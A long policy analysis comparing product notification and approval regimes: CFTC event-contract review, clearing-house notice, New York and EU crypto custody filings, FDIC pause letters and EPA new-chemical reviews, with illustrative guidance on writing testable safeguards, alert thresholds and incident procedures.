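The article says the two orders should end the complaint that self-certification runs on autopilot. They show that the CFTC can stop a listing, but they are weak evidence of how many filings anyone reads when one exchange lists 162,000 contracts a day. In November, *Trump's CFTC Probes Kalshi and Polymarket While Defending Prediction Markets* (IBTimes UK) cited a Politico report that the agency was also investigating whether Kalshi had properly notified it of dozens of contracts. Kalshi called the matter a procedural error over a handful of filings, and the CFTC had announced no charges.

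### The rule proposed in June 2026

The CFTC's proposal of 12 June 2026 would set a timetable for the public-interest review. The commissioners would have to start a review within ten days of a contract's listing by issuing a written notice that names the terms and concerns at issue. Counting from that notice, staff would set out their case by day 15, and the exchange could reply by day 30, with or without changes to the contract. Staff could send the commissioners a recommendation by day 60, the exchange could answer it by day 70, and the commissioners would decide by day 90. For the football contract, with notice on 10 June, those dates would be 25 June, 10 July, 9 August, 19 August and 8 September.

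The proposal also includes a rule, previously missing from section 40.11, that if the CFTC issues no order in time, the review ends and trading may continue.

These steps would make a ban fairer and harder to overturn in court. They would also help an exchange that is willing to fix its contract, because under the old procedure it could face a simple yes or no on the version it filed. But the agency would have ten days to notice a doubtful contract among thousands. It could review similar contracts together, but it could not ban a whole category in advance, because it believes that would amount to making a regulation without the required public consultation. It expects exchanges to read its decisions and avoid similar contracts. That may work for exchanges that plan to stay in business for decades, but it is less likely to work for a new exchange whose most popular contract is the doubtful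 one.

The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026, and it takes effect 60 days later, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The agency defined gaming as the game itself, such as a sports match, and rejected a definition based on betting. The football contract could therefore still be reviewed, while a contract on an election would not count as gaming merely because people bet on it. The final rule keeps the 90-day process, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

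### Sixty days for clearing houses

The same regulations require much longer notice from some clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a derivative and pays if either defaults, so its own failure could spread losses to everyone who trades through it. Under section 40.10, "systemically important" clearing houses, those whose failure could endanger the wider financial system, must give the CFTC at least 60 days' notice of any change that could materially affect the nature or level of their risks.

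Typical examples are a new method of calculating margin, the deposit that traders must keep with the clearing house, and a new plan for handling a member's default. The notice must describe the expected effect on the clearing house, its members and the market, and how the clearing house will manage any new risk. The Federal Reserve gets a copy. If the clearing house decides that a change is too minor to require notice and the CFTC disagrees, the agency can make it withdraw the change and file a notice.

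The 60 days restart when the CFTC receives any further information it has requested, and the CFTC can add 60 more if the change is novel or complex. If the CFTC does not object in time, the change can still go ahead. To avoid harmful delay, a clearing house can ask for a faster answer on the ground that the change reduces risk, and in an emergency it can make the change first and notify the CFTC within 24 hours.

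A 60-day wait is a relatively small burden for a clearing house, which needs months to design and test a new margin method and can file while that work continues. An exchange that wants to list a contract on next week's court ruling cannot wait that long. Harm from an event contract is also easier to reverse than harm from a faulty margin method that leaves a clearing house short of money in a market crash. If the CFTC bans an event contract that is already trading, it expects the exchange to cancel it and return what buyers paid, including fees. The buyers would still lose any profits they had not yet taken and any protection the contract gave them.

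### What a wait costs and what it buys

Exchanges have objected for decades to waiting. In 1976 an advisory committee told the CFTC that actively traded contracts nearly always bring some economic benefit, that unsuccessful ones generally just go untraded, and that making exchanges prove a contract's purpose would hamper innovation. At a congressional hearing in 1982, an executive of the Minneapolis Grain Exchange called the approval process "very costly and time consuming".

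The committee's argument works well for an unappealing wheat contract, which will fail to find buyers. It is weaker for a contract that people buy eagerly because they can influence the result or already know it. Heavy trading in such a contract may be a sign of trouble. Terry Duffy, the chief executive of the exchange group CME, has questioned whether the CFTC should have let potentially manipulable prediction contracts trade. CME competes with the new exchanges for traders, but it also depends on quick filing, because its exchanges, clearing house and swap platform together submit hundreds of filings a year.

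A rough calculation shows how the arguments fit together. Waiting is worthwhile if

*S × H > N × c × W*

where *N* is the number of filings, *c* the cost of one day's delay to each, *W* the length of the wait in days, *S* the number of harmful products that reviewers stop because they had the time, and *H* the harm each would have done beyond what later action could repair.

Suppose exchanges file 1,000 contracts a year and each day of delay costs $1,000 per contract. A 45-day wait costs $45 million. If ten of the contracts are harmful and staff stop five, each of the five would have to do $9 million of lasting damage to justify the wait. A ten-day wait costs only $10 million, and if staff still stop four, the figure falls to $2.5 million. If filings rise to 10,000 and the same staff, working at full capacity, still stop five, the 45-day wait costs $450 million and each of the five would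 have to do $90 million of lasting damage.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a longer wait is a poor response to a surge in filings. The cost of the wait grows with every filing, while the benefit is limited by how many filings the staff can read. The calculation leaves out two points in favour of waiting. Some firms will not file their worst products at all, and some can file early enough that the wait delays nothing. It also leaves out the benefit to customers of getting a useful product sooner.

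The calculation favours a short wait for everyone and a longer one for the few filings that need it. Section 40.6 of the CFTC's rules comes closest to this. An ordinary rule change waits ten business days, and staff can delay one that raises questions for 90 more days without alleging a violation. Both sides know the latest date the wait can end, unlike banks that sought approval for crypto-assets from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The CFTC has no such power over new contracts. In October it had to open false-certification cases, which, at least for the basketball contracts, mainly produced a better-organised filing. The lack of a mild way to pause a launch is probably a bigger weakness of self-certification than the one-day notice. A stronger power would still depend on commissioners willing to use it, and the present leadership has firmly defended these markets.

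The rules for AI models should also depend on how far harm can be undone. A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights, so a drafter could accept a short notice for hosted access and require a longer wait before the release of weights, instead of setting one period for both, such as the 30-day window in the federal review of 2026.

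## Writing the filing: safeguards, monitoring and incident procedures

The drafter of a notification rule also has to decide what a firm must put in its filing. The Office of Thrift Supervision accepted four sentences, but the New York Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks, asks for far more from a bank that plans to deal in virtual currency. In a letter of 15 December 2022, it told these banks and the New York branches of foreign banks to get its approval before starting any "new or significantly different" virtual currency activity. The department's definition of that phrase closely follows the materiality test it applies to licensed crypto firms.

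A bank must contact the department at least 90 days before it plans to start. The department then confirms whether the activity needs approval, lists the documents it wants and sets an expected timeline, according to Mayer Brown's *Virtual Currency Activity Prior Approval Requirement Established by NYDFS* (2022). The review may take longer than 90 days. An approval covers only the activity the bank described, and other banks cannot rely on it. A bank that hires an outside company to run the service may still need approval.

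### What New York asks for

The department sorts the information into six categories. Cullen and Dykman's *New York Department of Financial Services Releases Virtual Currency Guidance* (2022) and Alston & Bird's *New York State Department of Financial Services Outlines Prior Approval Process* (2022) describe most of what goes into each:

- The business plan covers the reasons for the activity, its phases, the legal entities involved, the technology, the flow of funds and any outside companies.
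- The risk management section explains how the bank will identify, measure, monitor and control each risk, within limits its board has approved. It includes policies on cybersecurity, fraud, money laundering, business continuity and the handling of wallets and keys.
- The governance section explains how the board and senior managers approved the product, what they understand about its risks, and which directors or committee will oversee it.
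- The consumer protection section analyses the effect on customers and attaches the agreements they will sign, the disclosures they will see and samples of the marketing.
- The financial section estimates the effect on the bank's capital and on its ability to pay its debts on time, with projected accounts, costs and fees.
- The legal section explains why the bank may lawfully offer the product and what the main legal risks are.

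A supplemental checklist lists documents that may be relevant, and the bank decides which apply to its plan (Cravath, *Summary of New York Department of Financial Services Virtual Currency Guidance*, 2022). On money laundering, for example, the department suggests sending the bank's policies, its risk assessment, the method behind that assessment and the latest independent review of the compliance programme. Money Laundering Watch's *NYDFS Releases Virtual Currency Guidance for Banking Organizations* (2022) adds that the method should cover how the bank monitors transactions and checks who its customers are.

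### From a brief summary to hundreds of pages

The department used to ask for much less. Under its 2006 guidance on new products, a bank could seek approval with "a brief written summary of the products involved and the business proposal". If that raised questions, the department could request a formal submission with business and legal analysis. Under the same guidance, most new products needed no review.

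A bank drafting the 2022 submission from scratch would probably write hundreds of pages, according to Davis Polk's *NY DFS Virtual Currency Guidance for Banking Organizations*. This is the law firm's estimate, not a count of real filings, and the firm adds that a bank can refer to documents it already has. A bank can also reuse a filing it made to a federal regulator if it matches each part to the department's list. This option is less useful than it was in 2022 because banks no longer need federal approval or non-objection for these activities, so they have less reason to write a federal filing.

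The letter was still in force in autumn 2025. Gibson Dunn's *NYDFS Expands Blockchain Analytics Expectations to Banks* (2025) reports that the department reaffirmed the requirement, including the 90 days, on 17 September 2025. A month later, the consultancy BRG's *Notice on Use of Blockchain Analytics for New York Banking Organizations* (2025) also treated it as current. BRG links to a copy on the department's website with "rev" in its file name, in a folder dated April 2025. A bank should work from that copy, not one it saved in 2022.

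Mayer Brown expected the letter to slow New York banks down, particularly those used to changing their products quickly. The law firm Chapman and Cutler similarly noted in 2025 that federally chartered banks can reach the market sooner because they don't need the department's approval. These predictions are plausible, but both firms advise banks and neither measured any delay.

One clear advantage of the 2006 procedure was that a bank wrote only a page or two about an unremarkable product, and only doubtful products led to a long submission. The 2022 letter keeps a short first contact, but then requires a submission covering all six categories for every activity that needs approval.

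### The European notification

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-AssetsRegulation (MiCA) has a lighter procedure for firms that already hold a financial licence. A new company must apply for authorisation before it offers crypto services, but a bank only has to notify its national regulator at least 40 working days before it starts. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, reproduces the provision in *Article 60 Provision of crypto-asset services*. A bank can offer any crypto service this way, while an investment firm can offer only the equivalents of services it is already licensed to provide. A bank that loses its banking licence also loses the right to offer crypto services.

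The contents overlap heavily with New York's list. Under European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/303* (2025), a bank planning to hold customers' crypto-assets must provide:

- a three-year programme of operations, including the countries and numbers of clients it is aiming for, its marketing, its staff and a financial forecast with stress scenarios;
- a business continuity plan, including what happens if an outside provider fails or a key person dies;
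- its controls against money laundering;
- technical documentation of its computer systems, with a version in non-technical language;
- its procedures for keeping clients' assets separate from its own and for approving the use of cryptographic keys; and
- its custody policy and standard client agreement.

The European list has no separate section on governance or on whether the product is lawful. The regulation already allows banks to offer these services, so a bank does not have to argue that they are lawful.

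The bank enters all this on the standard form set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/304* (2025), or uses the form to refer to attached documents. Its legal representative signs the form, declaring that the information is accurate, complete and up to date. The bank must mark anything that relates only to the future and report changes without undue delay. The regulator acknowledges receipt within five working days.

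The regulator then has 20 working days to check whether anything is missing. If so, it sets a deadline of up to 20 more working days, and the 40-day period pauses until that deadline passes. FIN LAW's *Notification Procedure as a Fast Track for Existing Institutions* (2026) concludes that the procedure can take 60 working days. Ignoring public holidays, a bank that wants to open a custody service on Tuesday 1 June 2027 would have to notify its regulator by 6 April. If the notification lacked a document and the regulator used the full extension, the earliest opening date would move to 29 June. In New York, the same bank would have to contact the department by 3 March and would still need its approval.

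Under Article 60, the regulator's requests for more information after the first do not pause the notice period, but the bank may not start while its notification is incomplete. If the regulator finds a second gap on day 39, it is unclear whether the bank can start two days later.

### The white paper for buyers

MiCA also has a filing for the crypto-asset itself. Someone who offers a new token to the public normally has to publish a white paper describing it to buyers. Stablecoins, which aim to hold a steady value, have their own rules. For other tokens, the offeror must send the white paper to the regulator at least 20 working days before publishing it, but the regulator cannot require approval, according to ESMA's *Article 8 Notification of the crypto-asset white paper*. The offeror must also explain why the token is not a stablecoin or a product that falls outside MiCA. That explanation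 may be much of the notice's value, since it lets the regulator catch a token filed under the wrong rules.

ESMA's *Disclosure items for the crypto-asset white paper* lists what the white paper must contain, including the offeror's finances over the past three years, the technology and the risks. The offeror must describe any measures that reduce the technical risks and the result of any audit, but it does not have to monitor anything or have an incident procedure. One of the most precise items is the number of days in which an investor who phones or emails will get an answer.

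ESMA warns on its *Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA)* page that no regulator has reviewed or approved the white papers in its register. The papers have had to be machine-readable since 23 December 2025, which makes them easier to compare but no more reliable. A bank that only holds customers' bitcoin does not need a white paper, because it is not offering a token.

### Telling a commitment from an assurance

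A bank could complete the New York or European filing without committing itself to much. The European check covers only whether the required information is there, and most of that information describes procedures. The Commission's list does not specify alert levels or response times.

A reader can test any commitment in a filing by asking what record would show that the bank had broken it. Only some of MiCA's custody duties, in ESMA's *Article 75 Providing custody*, pass this test. A custodian must send clients a statement of their holdings at least every three months, so a client who received one in January and nothing by May can show a breach. The custodian must also have procedures for returning clients' assets "as soon as possible", but a client who waits nine days would have to argue about what was possible.

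A sentence that passes usually states who will act, what they will do, by when, and where the bank will record it. Words such as "promptly", "robust" and "where appropriate" are a warning sign because they let the bank decide afterwards what they meant. Statements that nobody needs to audit, such as the bank's reasons for wanting to enter the crypto business, don't need this detail.

A promise can pass the test and still be a bad one. "We will keep no more than half of customers' coins online" is easy to check but would be reckless. Passing also does not show that the bank will keep the promise, although it makes a breach much easier to prove.

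Banks have a reason to stay vague, because a bank that promises to act within 15 minutes and takes 20 has broken a written commitment, while one that promised to act "promptly" has not. A bank that gives precise numbers may also need a new approval to change them, since New York requires one for a change that may make a product significantly different from what the department approved. A regulator that wants numbers should therefore require them from every bank, so that those that volunteer them are not at a disadvantage. Precise security details could help a thief, so they belong in the regulator's copy and not in the customer agreement.

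### Safeguards for a custody service

Suppose a bank expects to hold bitcoin worth $200 million for 10,000 customers. The figures and procedures below are illustrative, and neither regulator prescribes them.

Whoever has the private key to some bitcoin, a secret number that authorises transfers, can move it. A custodian keeps keys on its customers' behalf. Keys on a computer connected to the internet allow quick withdrawals but are easier to steal, so custodians usually keep most of them offline. A weak entry in the safeguards field might read:

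> The bank uses industry-leading security, including offline storage and multiple approvals, to protect customers' assets at all times.

No record could show that this was false, short of the bank having no offline storage at all. A strong entry might read:

> Online wallets never hold more than 2% of customers' coins. When the share reaches 1.5%, software moves the excess offline. Moving coins out of offline storage requires three of five keys, whose holders work in three cities. The bank keeps its own coins in separate wallets. Every hour, software compares the register of customers' holdings with the balances on the blockchain, the public ledger of transfers. The bank keeps the results for seven years.

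A reader can ask for the wallet balances, the list of key holders and the hourly comparisons. The word "never" makes the 2% limit apply at all times, whereas a limit that applied only "at midnight each day" would let the bank keep 20% online at noon. Moving the offline coins takes three of the five keys, so two dishonest employees cannot steal them, and the bank can lose two keys without losing access.

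The 2% limit also lets a reader check the filing's financial section. Two per cent of $200 million is $4 million, the most a thief could take by emptying the online wallets once. The financial section should therefore show that the bank could absorb a loss of $4 million, or $8 million if the price of bitcoin doubled. Under MiCA, a custodian is liable for losses attributable to it, up to the market value of the coins when it lost them.

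Keeping the coins in separate wallets protects customers if the bank fails. New York updated its guidance on this for licensed crypto firms and specialised trust companies on 30 September 2025, and the guidance is a useful model for an ordinary bank too. Orrick's *NYDFS updates guidance on virtual currency custody and consumer protections in insolvency* (2025) explains that customers always keep beneficial ownership of their coins. Arnold & Porter's *New Crypto Guidance on Custody and Blockchain Analytics* (2025) notes the additional direction on sub-custodians, outside firms that help hold the coins. If the bank in the example used a sub-custodian, the European form would also require it to identify the company, disclose any conflict of interest and explain how it would supervise the work.

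Evidence from outsiders is stronger than the bank's own description. The Commission's regulation calls for an independent cybersecurity audit if one is available. Ideally the auditors attack the important systems first with almost no inside knowledge, then with an ordinary user's access, and finally with full technical information. The "if available" condition is a weakness because a bank that has never commissioned an audit can leave the item out.

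### Monitoring with alert levels

The weak version of the monitoring field is familiar from many corporate documents:

> The bank monitors transactions around the clock and investigates unusual activity promptly.

Because the bank has not defined "unusual", no one can show that it missed anything. A strong version gives the warning and stop levels. In this example, an analyst must open a case within 30 minutes of a warning. At the stop level, the software halts the withdrawals concerned and calls the duty security officer.

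| What the bank measures | Warning level | Stop level |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained shortfall between the blockchain and the register | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| All customers' withdrawals in any hour | $500,000 | $1 million |
| All customers' withdrawals in any 24 hours | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| One customer's transfers in a day, compared with the amount they said to expect | 2 times | 5 times |
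| Risk score of the receiving address, from 0 to 100 | 60 | 85 |

The last two rows follow New York's guidance on blockchain analytics, software that traces coins through their past transfers. The department first wrote the guidance for crypto firms, and in September 2025 it urged banks to consider such tools. According to Chapman and Cutler, the department expects firms to compare customers' activity with expected thresholds and look for red flags, such as use of a "mixer", a tool that hides where coins came from.

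The bank needs several measures because a theft can get past some of them. Suppose a thief with stolen customer passwords withdraws $400,000 an hour. The register matches the blockchain, because the withdrawals look genuine, and the hourly total stays below the warning level. Under the 24-hour row, the warning comes within four hours and the software halts withdrawals after five, at $2 million. Without that row, the thief could empty the online wallets of $4 million in ten hours. The bank could still lose $2 million, so it might choose lower levels if its normal withdrawals allowed.

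Alert levels that are too low also cause problems. If half of one per cent of the 10,000 customers exceed twice their expected transfers on an ordinary day, analysts receive 50 warnings. At half an hour each, these take 25 hours to review, which requires roughly four full-time analysts. If the staffing plan provides for two, the bank will miss its own deadlines or close cases without reading them. A good filing therefore shows how often each level would have triggered an alert on past data, since a level that would never have triggered one is as suspect as a level that would have triggered them all day.

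### The incident procedure

Incident procedures attract the vaguest writing, perhaps because nobody likes to promise what they will do in a crisis:

> In the event of an incident, the bank will activate its response plan and inform customers and regulators as appropriate.

A strong version gives each step to a role and starts the clock when the stop alert sounds:

> - Within 15 minutes, the duty security officer checks that withdrawals have stopped and, if they haven't, stops them by hand. The officer doesn't need permission to do this.
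> - Within 1 hour, the head of custody moves the remaining online coins into offline storage and estimates the loss.
> - Within 4 hours, the chief risk officer phones the bank's contact at the regulator, even if the cause is still unknown.
> - Within 24 hours, the head of customer service tells every affected customer what is missing.
> - Within 10 working days, the finance director replaces the missing coins.
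> - Withdrawals restart only after the chief risk officer and the director responsible for custody have both signed.

An annex would list the names, phone numbers and deputies for each role, so that the bank could update it when someone leaves. Any shorter legal deadline would still apply.

Many procedures count deadlines from when the bank "confirms" an incident, which lets it delay every deadline by taking longer to confirm. Counting from the stop alert avoids this, because the software logs the time of the alert and the bank cannot choose it afterwards. If the bank promises to replace stolen coins, it also has to specify whether it will return the same number of coins or pay customers their value at the time of the loss. If thieves took bitcoin worth $1 million, buying replacements after a 20% price rise would cost the bank $1.2 million. Paying customers the value at the time of the loss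 would cost only $1 million, and MiCA's cap on liability would allow it.

A reviewer can then test the procedure against difficult scenarios. If the head of custody is on a long flight at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a deputy must be able to move the coins. If three of the five key holders are at the same conference and an accident there incapacitates them, nobody can open the offline storage, and customers cannot withdraw their money. The Commission's question about the death of a key person covers part of this, but a bank could answer it with one reassuring sentence.

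The bank can also rehearse its incident procedures before it files. Suppose it reports that in a drill on 14 February 2027 the duty officer stopped withdrawals after 11 minutes, but reaching the regulator took five hours because the phone number was out of date. The regulator can check that account against the drill's log before the service opens, and the bank has a month or two to correct the number.

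## Reviewing a filing: questions, deadlines and staff

The regulator's staff first check that a filing has the required parts, without judging their content. Few filings fail this check at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reviews new chemicals. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, staff rejected 157 notices as invalid or incomplete between June 2016 and July 2025, and closed 2,299 others.

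Reviewers then ask questions. A reviewer of the custody bank's filing might ask how the bank would keep to its 2% limit on online coins if the software that moves coins offline failed. Such questions can improve a product before anyone uses it, but staff have to read the answers and sometimes redo finished work. In the six months to March 2025, the EPA completed 178 first risk assessments and reworked 80 earlier ones, for reasons such as new information from the company.

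A regulator's questions can also lengthen the wait. Suppose a firm files on 1 March 2027 under a rule with a 90-day wait and expects to launch after 30 May. On 12 April the regulator asks a question, and the firm answers three weeks later, on 3 May. If the clock pauses while the firm prepares its answer, as it does for the first request under the EU's crypto rules, the wait ends on 20 June. If the clock restarts when the answer arrives, as it does for American clearing houses, the wait ends on 1 August. A regulator can use a restart rule to postpone a launch indefinitely without refusing it, by asking a new question just before each deadline.

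At the end of the review, the regulator can clear the product, clear it with conditions, such as a limit on how much the firm may sell, or refuse it. If it does none of these by the deadline, the silence rule applies. American bank regulators and the EPA have had trouble at this last stage, for different reasons.

### Crypto notices at the American bank regulators

In three letters in 2020 and early 2021, the OCC told national banks that they could keep crypto-assets for customers, hold the dollar reserves behind stablecoins and use blockchains for payments. In November 2021, under a new acting head, it issued *Interpretive Letter #1179* (2021), which required a bank to tell its supervisory office what it planned, show that its controls were adequate and wait for a written non-objection before starting. In its announcement, the OCC (2021) described the change as reaffirming "the primacy of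 safety and soundness". Banks already in the business could continue but were supposed to notify their supervisors, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *OCC Issues Interpretive Letter Regarding the Authority of Banks*.

The FDIC sent its own letter, FIL-16-2022, on 7 April 2022. It asked the banks it supervised to report any crypto activity they were running or planning, with enough information for staff to judge the risks to the bank, its customers and the financial system. The FDIC promised feedback "in a timely manner". The Federal Reserve made a similar request of its banks that August.

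The FDIC's letter asked for something close to a bare notice and did not provide for approval, although banks came to experience it as an approval process. By January 2023 the agency knew of 96 banks that were active in crypto or interested in it. It had begun sending some of them what became known as pause letters, which asked a bank to hold off on a planned activity, or to stop expanding an existing one, and to send more information. The first went out in March 2022, before the agency had asked banks in general for notices.

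*FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), a report by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General, found that the agency had set no timeframe for reviewing what the paused banks sent and had never defined what would count as the end of a review. When one bank asked the FDIC to approve its plans, the FDIC replied that its 2022 letter did not provide for a non-objection, and asked the bank not to proceed until it received supervisory feedback.

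The published version of the watchdog's report omits the number of pause letters, at the request of the FDIC's senior managers. The FDIC later released all 25 letters, which it had sent to 24 banks, or about a quarter of the 96. On 5 February 2025, two days before a court deadline in a lawsuit over the records, the FDIC published 175 more documents, including correspondence with banks that had never received a pause letter. Travis Hill, its acting chairman, said that banks' requests had been "almost universally met with resistance", including repeated requests for information and silences lasting months, and that most banks "simply stopped trying".

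Hill had criticised the policy before he took charge, and the crypto industry had an interest in the same conclusion. Grewal (2025), the chief legal officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, cited the records lawsuit when he asked Congress to reverse what he called the "debanking trend". The watchdog's findings are better evidence than either man's account because the watchdog published them in October 2023, while the leadership that had sent the letters was still in office. That leadership accepted both recommendations and promised to act on them by 30 January 2024. An undated FDIC OIG page lists both as unimplemented.

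The regulators had reasons for caution. The total value of crypto-assets rose from about $132 billion in January 2019 to $3 trillion in November 2021, then fell to $1.2 trillion by April 2023. The agencies worried that crypto companies might suddenly withdraw their deposits, that a run on a stablecoin would drain the bank holding its reserves, and that one failure would cause others. In 2022 a crypto company went bankrupt after falsely telling customers for more than a year that the FDIC insured their money. In January 2023 the three bank regulators jointly warned that a bank holding crypto-assets of its own on a public blockchain was "highly likely" to be acting unsafely.

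Given those risks, supervisors could reasonably ask a bank to wait a few months while they learned how a product worked. An indefinite pause is much harder to justify, particularly since the watchdog found that the FDIC had listed the risks of crypto but had not assessed how serious they were. Without that assessment, staff had no basis for telling a bank that its controls were good enough.

The OCC's procedure was clearer because a bank knew it was waiting for a written non-objection. The agency has since published its *Summary of Interpretive Letter 1179 Requests*, which lists every formal request and links to the agency's formal responses.

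All three regulators reversed these policies in 2025. The OCC withdrew its requirement on 7 March through Interpretive Letter 1183, and it now reviews these activities during ordinary supervision. Compliance Cohort's *OCC Reaffirms That Certain Crypto-Asset Activities Are Permissible* lists the agency's reasons as reducing burden, encouraging responsible innovation and improving transparency. Later in March, the FDIC replaced its 2022 letter with FIL-7-2025. Hill had said in February that he wanted to give banks a way to enter crypto that was consistent with safety and soundness. The Federal Reserve withdrew its letter in April.

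The withdrawals ended both the notices and the waiting periods. A regulator that wanted only to know which banks were entering the market could have kept a one-page notice with no waiting period, and the count of 96 banks suggests that the notices were useful.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company that wants to make or import a new chemical in the United States must send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts. For decades, production could begin if the EPA took no action by the end of the review period. The agency made a formal finding on about 20% of notices and dropped the other 80% from further review. Staff could drop a notice after looking at the chemical and seeing little to worry about, but they did not have to record a judgement that it was safe.

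In June 2016 Congress reversed the silence rule. The EPA must now make a finding on every notice, and the company may not start until it does. The 90-day deadline remains, and the agency can extend it by up to 90 days for cause. If the agency misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. The EPA estimates that the change multiplied its workload by about five.

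The EPA chooses among five findings. If a chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company can go ahead freely. If the EPA has too little information, thinks the chemical may present such a risk, or expects large volumes or wide exposure, it issues an order that sets conditions or demands tests. If it finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical.

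An order applies only to the company that filed, so the EPA usually follows it with a rule for other companies. *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (National Law Review, 2026) describes rules that the EPA proposed on 2 November 2026. They would require any company planning a use outside the stated limits to give 90 days' notice and wait for the EPA's finding on that notice.

Outright refusals are rare. The EPA closed 2,299 notices between the reform and July 2025, clearing 787 without restrictions and 1,016 with them. It issued orders blocking only 23, either permanently or until the company produced more information, and a federal appeals court later cancelled nine of those orders. Companies withdrew the other 473, about a fifth of the total. Some presumably withdrew because they expected a refusal and others because they were tired of waiting, but the figures do not separate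 the two.

Outcomes have changed a great deal under the same statute. In fiscal year 2019, the EPA cleared 267 of 402 chemicals without restrictions. In 2024 it cleared 40 of 216 that way. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts only 13 such clearances in roughly the first half of 2026. Congress decided that a chemical would no longer be cleared if the EPA did nothing, but officials have had a lot of freedom in deciding what to conclude about each one.

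### A 90-day deadline that the agency rarely meets

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the reviews that the EPA completed from 2017 to 2022. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) reported that the EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time. Delays still seem common in 2026. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, counted 453 notices under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 were past 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year.

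The EPA's count of pending cases, which includes applications for exemption from full review, was 540 on 1 July 2025. Beveridge & Diamond put it at 584 in January 2026 and 571 on 1 June. The council's lower figure probably leaves out exemption applications.

Companies cause some of the delay. Of the 436 full notices pending in July 2025, 145 were waiting for the company to send the EPA information or sign an order. Companies also often agree to let a review run beyond 180 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. They have a reason to agree, because the EPA could otherwise find at the deadline that it had too little information and impose restrictions.

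Still, in the nine months to the end of June 2025, companies filed 125 notices and the EPA closed only 104. At that pace, the EPA would need about three years to clear the 436 notices already pending, even if no more arrived.

GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* notes that review delays could favour existing chemicals over new ones that might be safer. In a survey by SOCMA (2026), a trade association of specialty chemical makers, more than 60% of respondents said that reviews took over a year, and 70% said that they had cancelled projects because of delays. The association published the survey while lobbying Congress to change the law, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to answer.

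The Chemistry Council also blames the reform for a fall in filings, and says the steepest decline came in the 2017 fiscal year, the first full year under the new law. The EPA's figures show another large drop, from 753 notices and exemption applications in 2018 to 483 in 2019. Long waits may explain part of that drop, as may the higher filing fees the agency introduced in October 2018, at the start of the 2019 fiscal year.

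Environmental groups worry about what the programme approves. In August 2026 two of them asked a federal appeals court to review the EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors, according to *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026). Since manufacturers have also won cases against the agency, staff have to write each finding to survive a challenge from either side, which takes longer than letting a deadline pass.

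### Too few reviewers or a poor process

The EPA has attributed its delays to shortages of staff and money. The GAO agreed in 2023 that the agency had struggled to recruit and develop the people it needed. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) concentrated on management and found that the EPA lacked a systematic process for assessing its own performance. According to Borst's *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (2025), the GAO had sided with the manufacturers on the root cause of the delays.

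A watchdog group, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, blames the manufacturers as well. Its representative told Chemical Processing in 2023 that 36 scientists were handling all the requests, and that companies did not give them good information. These explanations are largely compatible. If a company sends a notice with too little information, and the agency has no standard way of catching the gaps early, a scientist will assess the chemical once on poor data and again when better data arrive. Nearly a third of the assessments completed in the six months to March 2025 were rework of this general kind.

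Staff numbers also matter. The EPA's workforce is about 20% smaller than it was under the Biden administration, according to National Law Review's *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026). But some of the agency's research scientists have moved to its chemicals office to help with late assessments, according to National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026).

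The Chemistry Council's president estimates in SmartBrief's *TSCA at 10* that company fees pay for roughly a quarter of the programme. The EPA's authority to collect them was due to end on 30 September 2026, and Congress extended it only to 11 December (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). Companies that complain about slow reviews therefore have a strong interest in keeping the fees.

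A dedicated team can clear one queue quickly, but the team's other work may be delayed. Chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less can qualify for a 30-day review. At the end of March 2025 the EPA had 79 of these applications waiting, and it gave them to a dedicated team, which assessed them all during April and May. Between 1 April and 1 July, the number of pending exemption applications fell from 137 to 104, while the number of pending full notices rose slightly, from 429 to 436.

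### How staffing and silence work together

Suppose a regulator receives 200 notices a year and has 90 days to answer each one. The table compares two such regulators, one with enough staff to review 280 notices a year and one that can review only 140.

| If the regulator has not answered by day 90 | Staff can review 280 a year | Staff can review 140 a year |
|---|---|---|
| The firm may launch | Staff review every notice in time. | About 60 products a year launch without a full review. |
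| The firm must keep waiting | Staff review every notice in time. | About 60 notices a year join the queue. After five years, a new notice waits about two years. |
| The rule sets no deadline and no end point | A prompt answer is possible, but no firm can count on one. | Firms wait indefinitely or give up. |

When a regulator has enough reviewers, it hardly matters whether its silence lets a firm launch. The rule matters once reviewers fall behind. If firms may launch without a response, customers and the public bear the risk of products that nobody has examined. If firms must wait, the delay hurts them and the people who would have benefited from the product. Staffing also limits how many AI models a government can test before release.

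If a firm may go ahead unless it hears back, the regulator mainly uses the notice to learn what is coming and to concentrate on the few filings that look dangerous. The EPA worked roughly this way before 2016, and derivatives self-certification still does. But a busy regulator may overlook a dangerous filing, and neither the public nor the firm can tell whether anyone read it.

If a firm must wait until the regulator responds, the length of the delay depends on the regulator's budget. A large chemical company with a hundred products can wait two years to launch one of them, but a start-up with enough cash for eighteen months would run out of money first. For the start-up, the delay has the same effect as a ban, and the regulator never has to refuse the product or defend a refusal in court.

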